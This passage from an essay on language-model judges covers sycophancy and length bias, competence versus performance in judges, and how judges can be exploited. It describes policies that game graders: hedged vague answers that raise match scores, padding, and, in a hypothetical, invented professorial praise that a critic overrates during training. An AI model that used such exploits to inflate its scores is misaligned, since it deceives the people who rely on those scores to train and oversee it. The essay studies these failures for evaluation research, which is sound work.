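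In a contrasting case about flattery, a user writes, "Whats 1 + 1.. 11 right?" Answer A calls this a fun trick and a clever response, but mentions that the sum is 2 in standard mathematics. Answer B says no and explains the difference between adding digits and placing them side by side. All 17 models that gave a consistent answer found A more sycophantic, and the models preferred B by 11 to 10. The people preferred A by 4 to 1, with two abstaining. Which answer is better depends on whether the user was joking. The label in the source dataset favours B, so a tester who relied on it would record a choice of A as an error of flattery, even though most of these people preferred A too.

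Across the 23 cases, the models' majority answer matched the people's on 54 of 55 comparisons of single qualities, but on only 13 of the 22 overall verdicts where the people had a majority. The researchers chose 21 of the cases because the models disagreed with each other on them, so these figures don't measure how often models and people disagree in general.

The data set for models alone is much larger, with 50,013 pairs of answers and 87 qualities. When two of the 19 more reliable judges picked different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the qualities on which each judge gave the same definite answer in both orders. Only about 22% of the total met that condition. If "no clear difference" counts as an answer, the judges agree less about qualities than about winners, after correction for chance. Agreement was lower on factual accuracy (64%) than on harmfulness (92%), so some disputes about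 the winner are disputes about what is true, which no choice of weights for the qualities would settle.

To measure prioritisation, *JudgeProfile* fits a weight for each quality that best predicts a judge's verdicts:

probability of choosing A = σ(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d records which answer has more of a quality, each w is the weight of that quality, b is a constant, and σ turns the sum into a probability. The weights describe the judge's behaviour and need not match how it reaches a verdict internally. When the researchers kept each judge's assessments of the qualities but fitted new weights to a dataset's labels, average agreement with those labels on new pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. So part of the mismatch came from how the judges weighted qualities they had already recognised.

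But the right weights depend on which labels you use. More verbose answers tend to win in Nectar, a dataset of AI preferences, and to lose in another dataset whose labels come from benchmarks. A judge with a fixed preference for length would look sensible on the first dataset and biased on the second.

This doesn't make every weighting acceptable. The fitted weights of one model, Gemma-3-27B, put empathy above correctness. That might suit a message to someone in mourning, but hardly a question about the dose of a medicine. A judge that recognized the dose was wrong and still preferred the kinder answer would be making a serious error about values, even though it had read the answer correctly.

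### Conventions that the judge never saw

Human labels reflect the raters' instructions and habits, so a judge given different instructions can disagree with the labels without misunderstanding anything. Suppose the raters were told to mark down any answer over 200 words, but the judge's rubric leaves this rule out. The judge will then look biased towards length only because it wasn't given the rule.

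Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found a pattern that may have such a cause. They tested three language models and two typed decision models on nine sets of human-labelled work. On all seven sets that used graded levels, the judges agreed with one another more than with the labels. On six of those seven, the three language models and Jev, one of the decision models, gave lower average ratings than the human labellers.

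The gap was especially wide for essays by language learners. The three language models matched the human level exactly on 14%, 15% and 30% of the ratings, while a human rater matched the average of the others on 51%. These figures may not mean that the models cannot tell a good essay from a bad one, because the models worked from rubrics that the researchers had written, while the human raters had each dataset's original instructions. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that unstated rating conventions could explain the low ratings, but they do not show this.

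The labels reflect one convention that a judge could not infer from any insight into good writing. Each label is the average of the raters' levels, rounded to the nearest whole level, with halves rounded up. Nearly 47% of the essay averages fell exactly halfway between levels, and rounding these up was enough to raise the average label by about 0.23 of a level.

But conventions may be only part of the explanation. The other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, had the same rubrics and matched 51% of the essay labels in its better setup, about as often as the raters matched one another. It may have learned how people use such scales from its additional training, or it may be better at judging essays.

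A judge can also score well on agreement with labels without knowing anything about what makes an answer good. On a set of long answers to everyday questions, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched 68% of the labels, and none of the judges did significantly better.

### A checklist for value errors

A judge's preference for a long or flattering answer counts as an error about values only if it passes all of these tests:

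1. The preference persists when the judge repeats the comparison several times, in both orders and with more than one wording of the prompt. The gap must be larger than the variation between runs.
2. The suspect feature causes the preference. A tester removes only the padding or the praise, and the score falls. Two separately written answers, such as the contract emails, differ in too many ways to show this.
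3. The feature does not help the person who asked. People like the intended reader must compare the two versions, with a tie as an option and enough raters that one vote cannot decide the result. Soumik did not do this for the padded pairs. Raters can be partial to length and flattery themselves, so they also need the time and information to judge properly.
4. The judge and the human raters worked from the same instructions, including any rules about length, ties and rounding.
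5. A reasonable difference in priorities cannot explain the choice. Either the longer or more flattering answer has no advantage to set against its faults, or people who see the trade-off clearly still reject the judge's verdict.

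## Competence and performance in a judge's mistakes

A judge that makes a genuine error about values may lack the relevant knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and fail to apply it. Linguists face the same problem when people make mistakes in their own language. In 1965 Noam Chomsky separated competence, what a speaker knows about the language, from performance, how the speaker uses that knowledge on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday". The speaker knows the past tense of "swim" and has slipped, whereas an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge.

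Psychologists use the distinction to compare different kinds of minds. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When researchers tested them with puppet shows, which require no hand control, the babies stared longer at objects that floated, evidently because they expected them to fall. A fairer test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, so researchers raised one among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

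Firestone wants the same care taken with machines, mainly image classifiers that make bizarre mistakes, such as labelling an overturned school bus a snowplow. Such a mistake may reflect a deep difference from human vision, or only a difference in how the machine receives images and which labels it can choose from.

The distinction between competence and performance also applies to success. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) contrasts a student who cheats on a test with one who knows the material but fails out of anxiety. A judge that always chose the shorter answer would be like the cheat. It would pass every test of whether it rejects padded answers, even though it couldn't recognize padding.

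Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, and performance as how closely behaviour meets that standard in practice. These definitions are meant to avoid a notion of knowledge that might fit only humans. They argue that researchers apply the distinction to language models almost entirely in one direction. Researchers readily suspect that a good result hides a lack of ability, but they assume that a bad result shows one. Millière and Rathkopf call this second habit auxiliary oversight.

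They also warn against mechanistic chauvinism, dismissing an ability because it works differently from the human one. A judge might detect filler by measuring how predictable each sentence is from those before it, without anything like a reader's impatience. This would still be competence if it worked on unfamiliar kinds of answers, whereas relying on a memorised list of stock phrases would not be.

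### Three sources of performance error

Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of factor that can make a language model fail at something it is able to do. Each gives a different explanation of why a judge might reward length.

Auxiliary task demands are requirements of a test that are unrelated to the ability being tested. One way to test a model's grammar is to ask which is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". Another is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. Hu and Frank, whose experiments Millière and Rathkopf cite, found that the second method often gives better results, so asking the models about grammar hid some of what they had learned.

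For a judge, the extra demand might be turning an assessment into a number from 1 to 10, or keeping five criteria in view at once. Neither is part of knowing whether a sentence helps the reader. If a judge rewards padding when it scores answers one at a time but not when it chooses between them, the scale is a plausible cause. Human raters often get guidelines and worked examples, which reduce such demands, while a judge may get a single line of instruction. Lampinen found that a similar mismatch distorted a comparison of people and models on nested sentences. The people had received training, and the models did as well as them or better once given a few examples.

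The second factor is a limit on computation. A language model does a limited amount of work for each token, so a judge that must begin its reply with a score can do little to check whether each sentence adds something new. Length is much easier to detect. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate this kind of limit with an experimental model that can repeat its internal computation before answering. The model had to fill a gap in a sentence about making lamps from glow sticks in jars, where someone needed larger jars because something was too big. It favoured "jars" after a few rounds, but switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. If a judge is limited in the same way, its preference for padding should shrink when it can write notes before scoring.

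The third factor is interference between mechanisms. Researchers trained small networks on modular addition (clock arithmetic) and found that a network could develop a general method but still make mistakes on new problems, because memorised answers disrupted the method until further training removed them. A judge might similarly contain one process that assesses content and another, learned from raters who liked long answers, that raises the score with length. More time or a simpler question might then not help. But the judge should still tell an informative answer from an empty one of the same length, because length would affect both scores equally. The networks learned only a single task, so they show that interference is possible but are little evidence of how common it is in judges.

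### When the answer key contradicts the judge

The clearest measured example of a judge failing at a task it can do concerns facts rather than values. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges questions with an answer key and asked whether each answer was correct according to the key. They then replaced the true key with a false one, either plausible or random. When the true key was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, for example, a plausible false key was Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, and a random one was Joyce John II, who has nothing to do with football.

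Each judge graded two answers under each key, one that matched it and one that didn't. A judge that rejected everything would therefore get 50%. A judge that ignored the key and relied on its own knowledge would do very well with the true key and get close to 0% with the false one.

| Judge | Random false key | Plausible false key |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 → 36.2 | 92.0 → 78.8 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 → 49.3 | 91.7 → 72.6 |
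| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0 → 85.2 | 99.2 → 95.7 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 → 49.8 | 99.1 → 77.1 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 → 95.3 | 99.4 → 98.1 |

*Grading accuracy in per cent on science questions, with the true key and then with the false key, in the tests by Lee and colleagues.*

The science questions produced the largest drops of the four datasets. On PopQA, which consists largely of "who" questions, Llama lost only 13.5 points with random keys. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset.

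The judges mostly erred by rejecting answers that matched the false key, but some also accepted answers that contradicted it. Qwen-2.5-72B was 35.1% accurate on the science questions with random keys. Its accuracies on the two kinds of answer must then add up to about 70%, so it accepted at least about 30% of the answers it should have rejected.

These judges could compare an answer with a false key. On a set of general questions, Llama was 92.8% accurate when the false key was plausible and 64.2% accurate when it was random. Errors were also more common when the false key named a very famous person, and less common for facts that change quickly, where a model's beliefs are likely to be weaker. The wrong verdicts here are therefore evidence that the judge knows something, since a judge that had no information about Buffon would presumably have had less trouble following the key.

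Lee and colleagues conclude that judges rely too much on their own beliefs, but one of their tests complicates this. They took questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the dataset's, and used the judge's answer as the alternative key. A judge that always put its own belief first should have been less accurate with the dataset's key, which contradicted that belief, but accuracy was nearly the same with either key. Disagreement alone apparently isn't enough to make a judge abandon the key. It may do so only when its belief is strong or the key is absurd.

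Some of the refusals may be sensible, since a human marker who saw Joyce John II listed as a famous goalkeeper would suspect a misprint. But the judges had instructions to grade by the key, and GPT-4o followed the key more often when the instructions were more emphatic. On the general questions, the average gap between its accuracy with true keys and with random false keys fell from 37.3 to 22.5 points.

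### Padding in answer matching

Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, tested length directly, also with an answer key. They had two models answer difficult exam questions in three or four concise sentences, and then again in 10 to 15 sentences. Four judges decided whether each answer matched the key. The longer answers generally scored no higher than the concise ones, and often lower. (One small judge, Gemma-2-2B, was an exception on one of the two datasets and gave inflated scores in general.)

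This is weaker evidence about padding than it seems, because the long answers were new texts, not padded copies of the short ones. A model that writes 15 sentences has more opportunities to contradict itself, which could lower the score and hide a small bonus for length. The result also doesn't show whether the judges know that readers dislike filler, because checking an answer against a key only requires a judge to ignore the extra sentences.

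Still, the result fits the idea that a narrow question removes a demand that open-ended grading imposes. To confirm that, the researchers would have needed to show that the same judges reward length when grading the same answers for overall quality.

They also compared yes-or-no verdicts with graded scores from 0 to 1. In one attack, they told the answering model to be vague and to mention several possible answers when it was unsure. On the harder dataset, this turned a "no" into a "yes" for 0% to 9% of the questions, depending on the models, but raised the graded score for 13% to 49%. Much of that difference arises because any rise in a graded score counted as a success, even from 0.3 to 0.4. The averages are more informative. For vague answers from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the average graded score rose in seven of eight comparisons and the average yes-or-no score rose in three, all by small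 amounts.

A graded scale gives a judge more room to slightly favor answers for irrelevant features. But if a critic scores only yes or no and every answer in a group is correct, they all get the same score, and the policy learns nothing about which one was clearer or more concise.

Answer keys don't solve the problem in general. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, test a judge's knowledge of a task separately from its grading, because a judge may be lenient without a key for reasons other than ignorance. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues found only a weak correlation between how well 11 models answered questions and how well they judged answers, even though both abilities draw on the same knowledge. Their remedy is to have the judge answer the question first and use its own answer as the key. This brings the judge's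 knowledge into the grading, which helps when there is no better key but does harm when the task is to follow someone else's. Li, Wang and colleagues argue in *Curse of Knowledge* that additional material can also mislead a judge in complex grading tasks.

### Whether more time helps

Linguists disagree about whether the distinction between competence and performance suits language models. Katzir (2023), in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, argues against treating the models as accounts of what human speakers know. Chesi (2025) compares a network's architecture to the capacity that lets people learn a language, and thinks a trained model expresses something very similar to an adult's mature competence. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, thinks it may have been premature for others to use the distinction to dismiss language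 models as mere records of usage.

Sceptics can object that a person who stumbles over a sentence with several nested clauses can usually work it out with a pencil and a few minutes, which is a good reason to say the person knew the grammar all along. A language model that answers immediately, however, does the same computation no matter how long anyone waits. If extra time never corrects its mistakes, the sceptics argue, the model seems to have no hidden competence.

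The objection is right about waiting, but a model can get the equivalent of extra time by writing intermediate steps. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, can't solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass, and that each additional token it writes extends what it can compute. Developers train reasoning models to use such steps, and at least some of these models solve more hard problems when allowed more tokens. The analogy with the pencil is fairly close for these models.

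The evidence on whether reasoning reduces judges' errors is mixed. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost 13.8 points on the science questions with random keys, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. But the two versions were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time to think. When Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason step by step, its gap between true and random false keys widened on three of the four datasets, from 48.7 to 66.2 points on the science questions. The gap narrowed on all four with plausible false keys. Their analysis suggests that writing out its reasoning made GPT-4o rely more on its own beliefs when the key was absurd. In Soumik's test, GPT-4o favoured longer answers when it reasoned first but was neutral on length otherwise. A shortage of computation can't fully explain a judge's errors if more computation sometimes makes them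 worse.

### Whether probabilities reveal competence

Another proposal is to look for competence in a model's probabilities. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared two ways of testing six models. To test subject-verb agreement, for example, a researcher can give a model "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word, or quote the phrase and ask the model which word is likely to come next. Comparing probabilities directly usually gave equal or better results, and the two methods' results differed more as the question moved further from next-word prediction. Hu and Levy suggest that a model's sentence probabilities could represent its competence and that its answers to questions could represent its performance.

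The proposal works for grammar because the two sentences differ by a word or so, but it is hard to apply to padding. Each added word multiplies a text's probability by at most one, so a long answer will almost always be less probable than a short one, whatever its quality. Dividing by length doesn't solve this, because repetition is easy to predict and would tend to raise the average. More fundamentally, an answer's probability measures how likely the model is to write it, and people often write padded answers that readers don't value.

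A tester could instead compare the probabilities the judge gives to the scores "8" and "9". That would reveal a weak preference that a single score doesn't show, but it would still measure the judge's response to a grading prompt, which Hu and Levy would count as performance.

Even for grammar, probabilities may understate what a model has learned. In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2024) trained probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activations to tell correct sentences from incorrect ones. For syntax, the probes scored 97%, while the models scored 56.1% when asked directly, on a task where guessing would give 50%. The two figures are not quite comparable, since the probes learned from labelled examples and their score includes a correction for chance patterns. Millière and Rathkopf also point out that information decoded from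 a network sometimes contributes little to what the network does. He, Nie and colleagues found that models did worse on meaning than on grammar with every method, so success with grammar is a poor guide to how well a model represents what readers value.

### Making the diagnosis testable

The most serious objection is that a defender can excuse any failure by a judge as a "performance error" by saying that the prompt was too hard or that some other process interfered. Linguists have a related problem, and Ramchand (2025) urges those in Chomsky's tradition to develop a theory of how competence connects with performance.

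Calling a mistake a performance error is a claim about its cause, so it should meet the same standards as other causal claims. The first requirement is that the judge gives the correct verdict in some fair test. A test is unfair if it supplies the knowledge it is meant to measure, for instance by telling the judge which three sentences are padding. Including examples in the prompt is a borderline case, because they might either explain the task or teach the judge what padding is. Examples of other faults, such as spelling mistakes, would be less likely to teach it what padding is.

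The defender must also name the factor responsible and use it to predict where the judge will fail and where it won't. For example, Lewis and Mitchell found that language models did worse at letter puzzles when the alphabet was scrambled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled puzzles require counting, which language models do badly without tools. Their explanation is testable because it predicts that models will also fail at other puzzles that involve counting, and will do better with a tool that counts for them.

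Finally, removing the factor must restore the correct verdict without changing verdicts that were already correct. An instruction to mark down long answers would stop a judge from rewarding padding, but it would also make the judge punish useful detail.

Suppose a tester has 100 pairs in which the longer answer is a padded copy of the shorter one, and 100 pairs in which the extra material is useful. The judge chooses the longer answer in 75 of the padded pairs and 90 of the useful ones. The tester suspects that the judge is doing too little computation, so the tester has it note what each paragraph contributes before it gives a verdict.

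| Longer answer chosen, padded pairs | Longer answer chosen, useful pairs | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | The judge could recognise padding, and the lack of room to check was the problem |
| 10 | 15 | The judge now prefers short answers in general |
| 75 | 90 | The notes made no difference, so this factor doesn't explain the error |

*Invented results for a judge that writes notes before its verdict.*

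The first result is evidence of a performance error only if it holds up on new pairs, because a tester who tries 50 prompts will probably find one that, by luck, seems to work.

The study by Lee and colleagues comes fairly close to meeting the conditions. The judges followed a false key when it was plausible, the strength of the conflict predicted many of their failures, and a less absurd key restored much of their accuracy. The study by Khatore and colleagues doesn't establish a performance error about length, because it doesn't show the same judges rewarding length.

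If the judge lacked competence, the third result would recur for every factor there is good reason to suspect. The judge would still reward padding when it compared answers instead of scoring them, when it had ample room to reason, and when the prompt contained a single criterion. It would also fail to tell informative answers from empty ones of equal length, and would do no better than chance at identifying the filler when asked directly. Another judge or a group of people should pass the same tests, since otherwise the tests may be at fault. A shortcut might also interfere under every prompt, and only evidence from inside the model could distinguish that from ignorance.

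A judge with only partial knowledge would pass these tests for some kinds of padding, such as repeated sentences, and fail them for others.

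## Whether understanding requires resistance to optimised inputs

A tester usually gives a judge ordinary answers, or ordinary answers with one thing changed. A judge used as a critic in training has a harder task, because training keeps pushing the policy towards whatever scores higher. Suppose a judge marks down padding in every test, but after long training the policy finds a useless answer, full of invented praise from professors, that the judge scores 10. Did the judge ever understand what makes an answer good?

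On a strong view of understanding, a critic with exploitable errors does not understand human values. Someone who grasps a concept can apply it correctly even to a cleverly chosen example, so a critic that fails when someone searches for its errors has only an imitation of the concept. On a weak view, understanding requires reliability only on the inputs a judge can expect to meet. A critic can then understand human values even if it misjudges an answer that took 100,000 attempts to find, just as a person can see even though optical illusions fool them.

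The strong view is best known from research on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model make a mistake. In one famous case, a network classified a picture of a panda as a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence, after a change invisible to people. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, quotes Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's worry that such networks build only "a Potemkin village that works well on naturally occurring data".

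### What search does to an imperfect judge

Any judge that makes errors will make larger ones, on average, on the answers a search selects. Suppose the true quality of a policy's answers is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the judge's score is that quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 0.5. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12.

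The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is about 3.62. Quality accounts for 1/1.25, or 80%, of the variance in scores, and therefore for 80% of the expected winning score:

expected quality of the winner = 0.8 × 3.62 ≈ 2.9

expected error of the winner = 0.2 × 3.62 ≈ 0.7

The errors average zero over all 1,000 answers but 0.7 in the winner, because an answer is more likely to win if the judge overrates it. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. It requires no deception and no particular weakness in the judge, and a panel of experts would suffer from it too.

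The winning answer is still excellent. A perfect judge would have picked one with a quality of 3.24, so the imprecision reduces the possible gain by about a tenth. Even a much worse judge, whose error has a standard deviation of 2, would pick an answer with a quality of about 1.4, better than roughly 93% of the answers, although error would make up four-fifths of the winning score.

Things change if the judge also has a rare, large flaw. Suppose it adds 10 points to one answer in 10,000, regardless of quality. A search over N answers includes at least one of these with probability

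1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ᴺ

and the overrated answer then wins almost every time.

| Answers searched | Winner's quality without the flaw | Chance that the search includes a flawed score | Winner's average quality with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.1% | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 9.5% | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.4 | 63% | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 3.9 | 99.995% | 1.3 |

*Expected results of choosing the highest-scoring answer, for a judge with a normal error of 0.5.*

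Without the flaw, a longer search always finds a better answer, but with it, searching 100,000 answers is no better than searching 10. Quality would fall more steeply if the flaw favoured bad answers, as an exploit usually does. A tester who checked 1,000 random answers would have about a 90% chance of never seeing the flaw.

Unlike picking the best of a fixed set of answers, training changes which answers the policy writes. GRPO with groups of 16 answers on each of 10,000 prompts scores 160,000 answers. If one of them triggers the flaw, its large advantage makes similar answers more likely, so the policy needs to find the flaw only a few times. But the policy gets no reward for an exploit it never writes, and some flaws may be too far from its usual answers for training to reach.

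People who understand good writing still slightly misjudge some essays, so the ordinary error in this example is almost no evidence that the judge lacks understanding. The rare flaw is harder to interpret. On the strong view, it shows that the judge never had the concept, even though the judge scores 9,999 answers in 10,000 about as well as anyone could ask. On the weak view, the judge has the concept but becomes unreliable when the search is long enough. A defender of the strong view can fairly say that the flaw existed before the search. But the flaw is a mistake about one answer in 10,000, and the defender still needs to show that nobody who makes such a mistake could have the concept.

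### How much a discovered failure proves

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine the usual form of that further argument. Applied to language models, it has three steps:

1. A model with a certain ability should succeed at any kind of task for which that ability is enough.
2. The model fails at one such task.
3. The ability is therefore no longer the best explanation of the model's successes, and we should be less confident that the model has it.

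They reply that a failure shows a lack of ability only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with having the ability. Language models used to miscount the letter r in "strawberry", for example, because they receive text as tokens rather than letters, which is more like a problem of eyesight than of thought. People also often say that Moses took two animals of each kind onto the Ark, though they know the story is about Noah.

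Failures found by searching also call for caution, because a search can find mistakes even in a judge that has the concept. Suppose a judge with the concept misjudges one answer in 10,000 and a judge without it misjudges one in 10. A mistake on a single randomly chosen answer is then 1,000 times as likely from the judge without the concept, so it is very strong evidence that the judge lacks it. But if a tester searches 100,000 answers, either judge will almost certainly make at least one mistake, so a report only that this happened is almost no evidence of whether the judge has the concept.

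The evidence about whether a judge has the concept comes from how many attempts it takes to find a mistake. If 10 attempts are enough, the result is about 650 times as likely from a judge without the concept as from one with it. So a report that "the judge can be fooled" should always state how many attempts it took and what the attacker knew about the judge.

### Knowledge and the chance of error

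The weak view needs an account of which inputs a judge can expect to meet. Vandenburgh (2023) provides one in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, although he asks when a model's users can know that its output is correct, not what the model itself knows.

Vandenburgh's main example is a system that detects Covid from chest X-rays. The hospital that trained it took the positive and negative images from different collections, which also differed in irrelevant ways, such as the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. The system learned to use those differences. It might still be right most of the time, but he argues that its users would not know that a given diagnosis was correct. Knowledge requires more than a true belief from a reliable source. If you look at a stopped clock that shows 8:14 when it happens to be 8:14, you have a true belief and a good reason for it, but you don't know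 the time.

On a popular account in the theory of knowledge, the belief lacks safety. A belief is safe if you could not easily have been wrong, meaning that it is true in all the similar situations in which you would hold it. The belief based on the stopped clock is unsafe because a minute later you would still have read 8:14 and been wrong. By analogy, a judge's score of 9 for a good answer is safe if the judge could not easily have given a 9 to a bad one.

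How easily a mistake could happen depends on the surroundings. The philosopher Alvin Goldman imagined a man driving through a district full of papier-mâché barn fronts that look exactly like barns. The man happens to look at one of the few real barns and correctly believes that it is a barn. His eyesight is as good as ever, but he doesn't know that it is a barn, because he could easily have been looking at a fake. Similarly, a detector that mistakes SARS for Covid can provide knowledge in a hospital where SARS never occurs, but not in one where it often does.

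Vandenburgh concludes that a model doesn't have to withstand every possible attack, only those that are likely where people use it. A zoo could paint mules to look like zebras and fool its visitors, but visitors to ordinary zoos still know they are looking at zebras. Keeping attackers away from a model's inputs can work as well as making the model harder to fool. He allows that stronger resistance may be necessary where nobody can secure the inputs and the attackers are sophisticated, as with bots on social media.

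This account supports the weak view in general but sets a demanding standard for a critic. The policy writes every answer that the critic scores, and training makes overrated answers more common. At the start, a 9 may nearly always go to a good answer. Later, the same critic may give most of its 9s to exploits, and then nobody can learn from a 9 alone that an answer is good, even when it is. The critic is then like the driver who has entered the district of fake barns. It would be odd to say that it has stopped understanding good answers, since nothing in it has changed except how far people can rely on its scores.

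A small mathematical example from Vandenburgh helps to explain why the use of a judge matters so much. A model has to say whether x is 0 or 1. It also receives an irrelevant number y, again 0 or 1, and computes

z = x + 0.3xy

It answers "1" if z is above 0.5. The irrelevant number affects z but never the answer, so the model is always right.

Now let x = 1 mean that an answer is good and y = 1 that it is long. When used only to label answers "good" or "bad", the model labels every answer correctly. But if a developer uses z itself as the reward, a good long answer earns 1.3 and a good short one earns 1, so the policy learns to write long answers. The model's knowledge of which answers are good is the same in both uses.

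### Fragile features that really predict

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) found that, in image recognition at least, the patterns an attacker exploits can be truly predictive of the correct label. A defender of the strong view could say that a judge favouring long answers has picked up a coincidence and learned nothing about good answers, but length may also be a predictive pattern.

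They treat a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has made the most damaging small change δ to every image:

E[minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not the feature is robust.

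To find out whether non-robust features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They altered ordinary photographs, too slightly to notice, until a standard classifier assigned each one to a randomly chosen class, and they labelled it with that class. A picture that plainly shows a dog might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

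The new classifier did well. The visible content of its training pictures had nothing to do with their labels, so it must have learned from the invisible alterations, and these must contain patterns that also occur in photographs of real cats. The result doesn't cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues mention that another researcher had constructed some that exploit no such patterns.

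Length looks like a useful, non-robust feature of answers, since longer answers are often more informative but a policy can reverse the relationship by padding. The analogy isn't perfect, because anyone can see padding. A judge that rewards length has probably learned something true about typical answers, but it has learned what tends to accompany a good answer rather than what makes it good. The experiment is a good reply to the claim that a fragile judge has learned nothing real, but not to the claim that it lacks the concept of a helpful answer.

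Buckner asks what kind of thing these invisible patterns are, and connects them to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman defined "grue" to mean, roughly, green before a certain date and blue after it. Every emerald examined so far fits "emeralds are grue" as well as "emeralds are green", so the puzzle is why we expect the next emerald to be green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped people to notice the properties that had been useful to their ancestors. Networks have a different history, so they may pick out other properties, and some of these may predict the world just as well. Buckner thinks progress in fields such as protein folding could come to depend on features that no human can perceive.

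But features that are useful for prediction can also be artefacts of the method. A lens flare in a photograph is good evidence of a bright light nearby, though there was no flare in the scene. Buckner argues that predictive success can't distinguish such artefacts from real properties that only machines detect, so researchers need a theory to separate them.

The defence that a machine may detect something real that people miss is less convincing for human values than for proteins. A protein folds as it does whether or not anyone can recognise the pattern. But if a pattern raises an answer's score and no reader would care about it even after a full explanation, it is hard to see how it could be part of what people value. At best, like the lens flare, it is a sign of something else that they do value.

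In an experiment that Buckner also discusses, Zhou and Firestone showed people meaningless images that had fooled image classifiers and asked which label a computer would give. For most of the images, people chose the computer's actual label well above chance. Zhou and Firestone suggest that the networks are good models of what things look like but can't distinguish looking like something from being it. Similarly, a judge might model accurately how a helpful answer sounds but have no separate check on whether the answer helps.

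### Superhuman Go programs

Go is a good test case because its rules settle beyond dispute who has won. The best Go programs are much stronger than any human player. Yet researchers trained opponents solely to beat a fixed copy of one such program, and these opponents won most of their games against it. They weren't good at Go in general, and even amateurs could beat them. One of their methods was to let the program surround a group of their stones, then surround the program's ring of stones from outside. The program didn't react until it was too late to save the ring. Human players learned this method and used it successfully too.

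On the strong view, the program never understood Go. That is hard to accept, because the program regularly beats the people who understand the game best, so understanding Go would have little to do with playing it well. On the weak view, the program does understand Go, since almost no ordinary game contains such a ring.

The program seems to lack one part of an understanding of Go. It can't reliably tell when a ring-shaped group is in danger, which a moderately good player can work out by counting. The defeats are excellent evidence of that gap but poor evidence about the program's grasp of openings or endgames. Similarly, a judge that gives a 10 to invented praise from professors may be missing something about authority and evidence but still understand a great deal about padding.

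The program also keeps losing in the same way. A person who fell for the trick would probably see afterwards what had gone wrong. The ability to recognise a mistake seems closer to what we normally mean by understanding than never making one. A tester can't ask a Go program to explain a lost position, but can ask a language model about an answer it overrated.

Whether the program understands the game hardly matters in practice. A student can safely use it to review an ordinary game, but it would be foolish to bet on it against someone who has been free to practise against a copy.

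### Turner's case against robust grading

If every grader fails under enough search, one response is to stop building systems that search for whatever a grader scores highly. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues for this in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two*. He considers robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural", and by robust grading he means capturing what people want in an objective so accurately that a highly capable system could safely pursue that objective directly.

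Turner is 95% confident that any objective for grading plans will give high marks to some plans for reasons unrelated to what its designers meant to grade. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, the system looking for errors would be smarter than people, and real tasks rarely have precise criteria. Nobody has found a robust objective even for making diamonds or putting a strawberry on a plate. Turner infers that the main difficulty is robust grading itself, not the complexity of human values. If he is right, a critic's failure under extreme search is weak evidence that it misunderstands values, because a critic that graded plans for making diamonds would fail too.

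Turner illustrates the problem with a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well. She could raise him to care about those things, or to care about *her judgement* that he does them. Both versions of the boy act alike at first. As the second grows cleverer, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously favours plans that involve the teacher, so the boy spends less time working and more time near the gym. In the extreme case, he finds a sequence of scribbles on a blackboard that would make her rate him at ten million instead of her usual eight or nine. The problem arises because her son is looking for her mistakes, even though she knows exactly what hard work is.

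A boy who cares about working hard has no reason to look for exploitable errors in his idea of hard work, so that idea can be imprecise. Turner points out that people manage with imprecise values all the time. One student cares a little more about grades and another a little more about learning, and both do well at school.

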